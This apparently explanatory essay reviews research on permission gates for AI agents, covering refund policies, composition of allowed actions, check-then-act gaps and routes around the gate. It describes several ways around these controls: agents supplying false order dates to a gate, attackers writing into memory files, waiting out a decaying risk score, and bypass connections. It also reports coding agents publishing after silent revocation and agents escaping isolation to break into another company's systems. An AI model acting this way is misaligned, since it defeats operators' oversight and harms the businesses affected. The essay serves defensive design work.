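The refund gate checks one request at a time, so an agent can issue two $499 refunds to the same customer. Each refund obeys the policy, but the shop loses $998. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) considers the general problem of agents whose actions each pass a check but together violate what the user authorised. In its example, a user lets an agent share when the user is busy, but not why. If the agent's choices depend on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview, those choices can reveal the reason even though no single disclosure is forbidden.

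A permission check that keeps a record of earlier actions can enforce a limit on a daily total. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that the existing AgentCore checks are stateless by design, and introduces Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences of actions. Such a rule would stop the second refund, but only if the operator thought to write it.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, distinguish unauthorised actions that the rules can recognise from those that pass every rule. They point out that, by definition, the operator's declared policy permits the second kind. The remaining gap is between that policy and what the operator intended, and the operator can narrow it by tightening the policy.

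They also derive a limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, however long the agent runs:

B + m − 1 + m/δ

m is the maximum number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one round, and B is the number of recognised violations after which the system halts. The last term covers irreversible actions that pass every rule. A second model checks each round, and δ is the lowest probability that it flags a round containing such an action and halts the agent. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 4 + 4 = 8. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises the limit to 204.

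The first part of the limit doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but the second depends entirely on δ, which the researchers assume. By the two-histories argument, if the checker can't tell an unintended action from an intended one, a δ of 0.5 means halting half of the honest rounds that look the same.

In simulated tasks, the system reduced the success rate of attacks from at least 88% to 0.1%. The preprint reports a single run with one set of models, and each of the five kinds of attack targeted a particular component of the defence. The tests therefore show that the components work as intended, but they are weaker evidence of how the system would handle attacks designed differently.

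Their tests also show why it is hard to decide how long a gate should keep its risk score high after an alarm. One version lowers the score by 30% each round and blocks a sensitive action while the score is at least 0.5. After an alarm at 0.8, the score falls to 0.56 and then to 0.39, so an adversary only has to wait two rounds. A version that never lowers the score after a serious violation stops this attack. However, in a test of the agent's work after the score had locked, the agent never completed all of its tasks.

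### Facts that the agent supplies

AWS's example refund policy has a second rule, which forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The gate takes that date from the agent's tool call, so it permits a refund on a 200-day-old order if the agent gives a date from last week. Like the rover's MoveRule, this rule constrains only the information the controller receives, which may be false.

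AWS notes that a customer's membership tier comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter, while the model supplies the inputs to a tool. If the agent proposes a $400 refund, the gate still checks the real amount, because $400 is what the shop would pay. The order date, however, is a fact the model could misstate, and the shop could look it up in its own records instead. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes how a separate program can add such information to the request before Cedar evaluates it.

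An agent can also indirectly affect the facts the gate relies on. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) considers gates that derive their policy from the user's instructions. An agent under an attacker's influence may be able to write to a saved transcript or memory file, which the surrounding software later reads back as if the user had written it. The proposed defence signs genuine user messages with keys the agent can't reach, and permits nothing if the signatures don't match. *ToolFence* (2026) assumes that the attacker can't change the user's request. But it lets a runtime judge extend the agent's permissions when a reasonable next step falls outside the initial policy, so its guarantee also depends on that judge.

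*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that several independent evaluators approve each high-stakes action. Each evaluator receives the same "justification proof", a record of the proposed action, the relevant context and the policy. If the context in that record is false, evaluators that don't check it elsewhere can all approve the action, and adding more evaluators that rely on the same false context doesn't help. The proposal's guarantees also assume that nobody has compromised the approval software. He and Yu developed OpenKedge, the system the proposal builds on.

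### When authority lapses before the action

A permission can become invalid between the gate's check and the action. For example, a manager might approve a refund, then withdraw the approval after the gate confirms it but before the shop pays. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) calls a system atomic if the check and the action are one indivisible step, and split if something else can happen between them. The paper claims that no split system can guarantee that its actions are permissible when they happen, however good its policy. It classes Cedar as split because another program carries out the action after Cedar decides.

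The proof constructs a run in which the gate permits an action, the environment then makes that action impermissible, and the system carries it out anyway. This requires the same action to be permissible before the change and impermissible after it. The stated assumptions don't guarantee that such an action exists, because they require only that the gate permits some action in some state, and that some change leads to a state in which some action is impermissible.

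Suppose an agent may always read a file and may never delete it, while other people keep editing the file. The first assumption holds for reading and the second for deleting, but a split gate's decisions are always correct here, so the theorem is false as stated. It becomes true if both assumptions must hold for the same state and action, as they do in Fernandez's example, where another program locks a file after the gate has permitted a write.

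The corrected theorem is a useful warning but adds little to its assumptions, which already include the possibility of a harmful change between the check and the action. It is also not an argument against locks or database transactions, because Fernandez counts a system as atomic if it holds one from the check through the action.

A rover can't lock an obstacle in place while it moves, but it can leave a margin. Suppose the obstacle can roll at most one unit closer between the rover's distance reading, r, and its move. If the rover moves only when r ≥ 3, it is still at least 2 units away when it starts to move, so the obstacle's roll between the check and the move can't make the move itself cause a collision.

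Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, proposes working out an agent's authority afresh before every action. The gate can execute, deny, or halt if a fact it needs is missing or too uncertain. Halting is a sensible third option, but two of the theorems prove less than they claim:

- One states that a system that doesn't recompute authority will eventually act on invalid authority if the world keeps changing. The proof simply assumes that a change makes the authority invalid. If a bank balance keeps varying between $600 and $700, a $500 transfer remains valid forever.
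- Another states that no action happens unless its authority is valid at that moment. In the published procedure, the system records the state of the world, checks the record, checks the same record again, and then acts. It misses any change after it made the record. The paper assumes elsewhere that check and action are atomic, which would close this gap, but the procedure doesn't make them so.

The second theorem also relies on what the system observes, so a false reading that looks certain would count as valid authority. Both papers are single-author preprints without experiments.

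*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is also a single-author preprint, but it includes experiments and proofs checked in Lean. It examines 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. Five involved stale authority, where an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the agent did.

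The proposed solution makes the service that carries out an action check a complete justification in the same indivisible operation. All the parts of the justification have to belong together. Suppose an agent wants to update a support ticket that is now at version 8:

| | Ticket version it was given for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | still live |
| Approval 4 | 8 | revoked |

A gate that checks separately for a live approval and for evidence about version 8 finds both, even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's rule rejects this combination. Under the rule, an accepted justification must contain a live approval and the ticket version it covers, and the service must confirm that this version is current. This proves that the live approval covers the current version.

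This argument is sound, but it depends on accurate records of which version each approval covered. It also applies only to facts that the policy lists and actions that go through the protected service.

In one experiment, coding agents fixed a bug and prepared to publish the result, but the owner silently revoked their permission to publish to the production system. With a check on the files alone, agents using three different models made the unauthorised change in all 12 cases. With the full check they never did, and in 11 of 12 cases they published to a test system for which they had separate permission. In other tasks, all five models mostly went ahead after a silent revocation, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice stopped nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models but fewer by the other two, so notices are useful but don't replace the check.

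### Routes around the gate

AWS's gate applies only to tool calls that go through its gateway. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, another republished AWS post, says that operators installing the gateway must choose whether to make agents use it exclusively or let it coexist with an older file of tool connections. If a connection in that file leads straight to the payment system, the refund proof no longer applies. In the TLA+ module, such a connection adds a step that sets paid' to any amount from 1 to 1,000, and the invariant fails immediately.

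Finding routes around a permission gate requires looking beyond the gate's rules. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) present a method that groups components into trust domains, each under one party's control, and searches for the smallest sets of domains that can make an action happen. The search includes software updates, account recovery and emergency overrides. A gate is impossible to bypass only if every feasible route to the action passes through it.

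Even then, one party may control the outcome. If the administrator who runs the refund agent can also edit the gate's policy, switch the gate off, or supply all the facts it checks, the agent and the gate are effectively one domain. In the researchers' analysis of a protocol from their own company, Havenlon, the normal route to an action needs five domains, but replacing a certificate reduces the number to three. Their preprint is conceptual and hasn't been peer reviewed, and they don't claim the method finds every hidden route.

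Keeping credentials away from the agent removes the most direct way to bypass a permission check. In Rhodes and Kang's (2026) *Proof of Execution*, only the component that carries out approved actions holds the credentials needed to make changes. They claim only to limit what the agent can do once an attacker controls it, not to prevent the attacker from taking control. They separately list the assumptions that cryptography can't guarantee, such as that every change appears in the record. They have tested the design only on a preliminary prototype from their own company.

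METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into another company's systems. The environment assumption that the agents were isolated had clearly failed. An engineer can test the corresponding assumption for the refund agent by trying to bypass the gate and reach the payment system from the agent's own computer, using every credential stored there.
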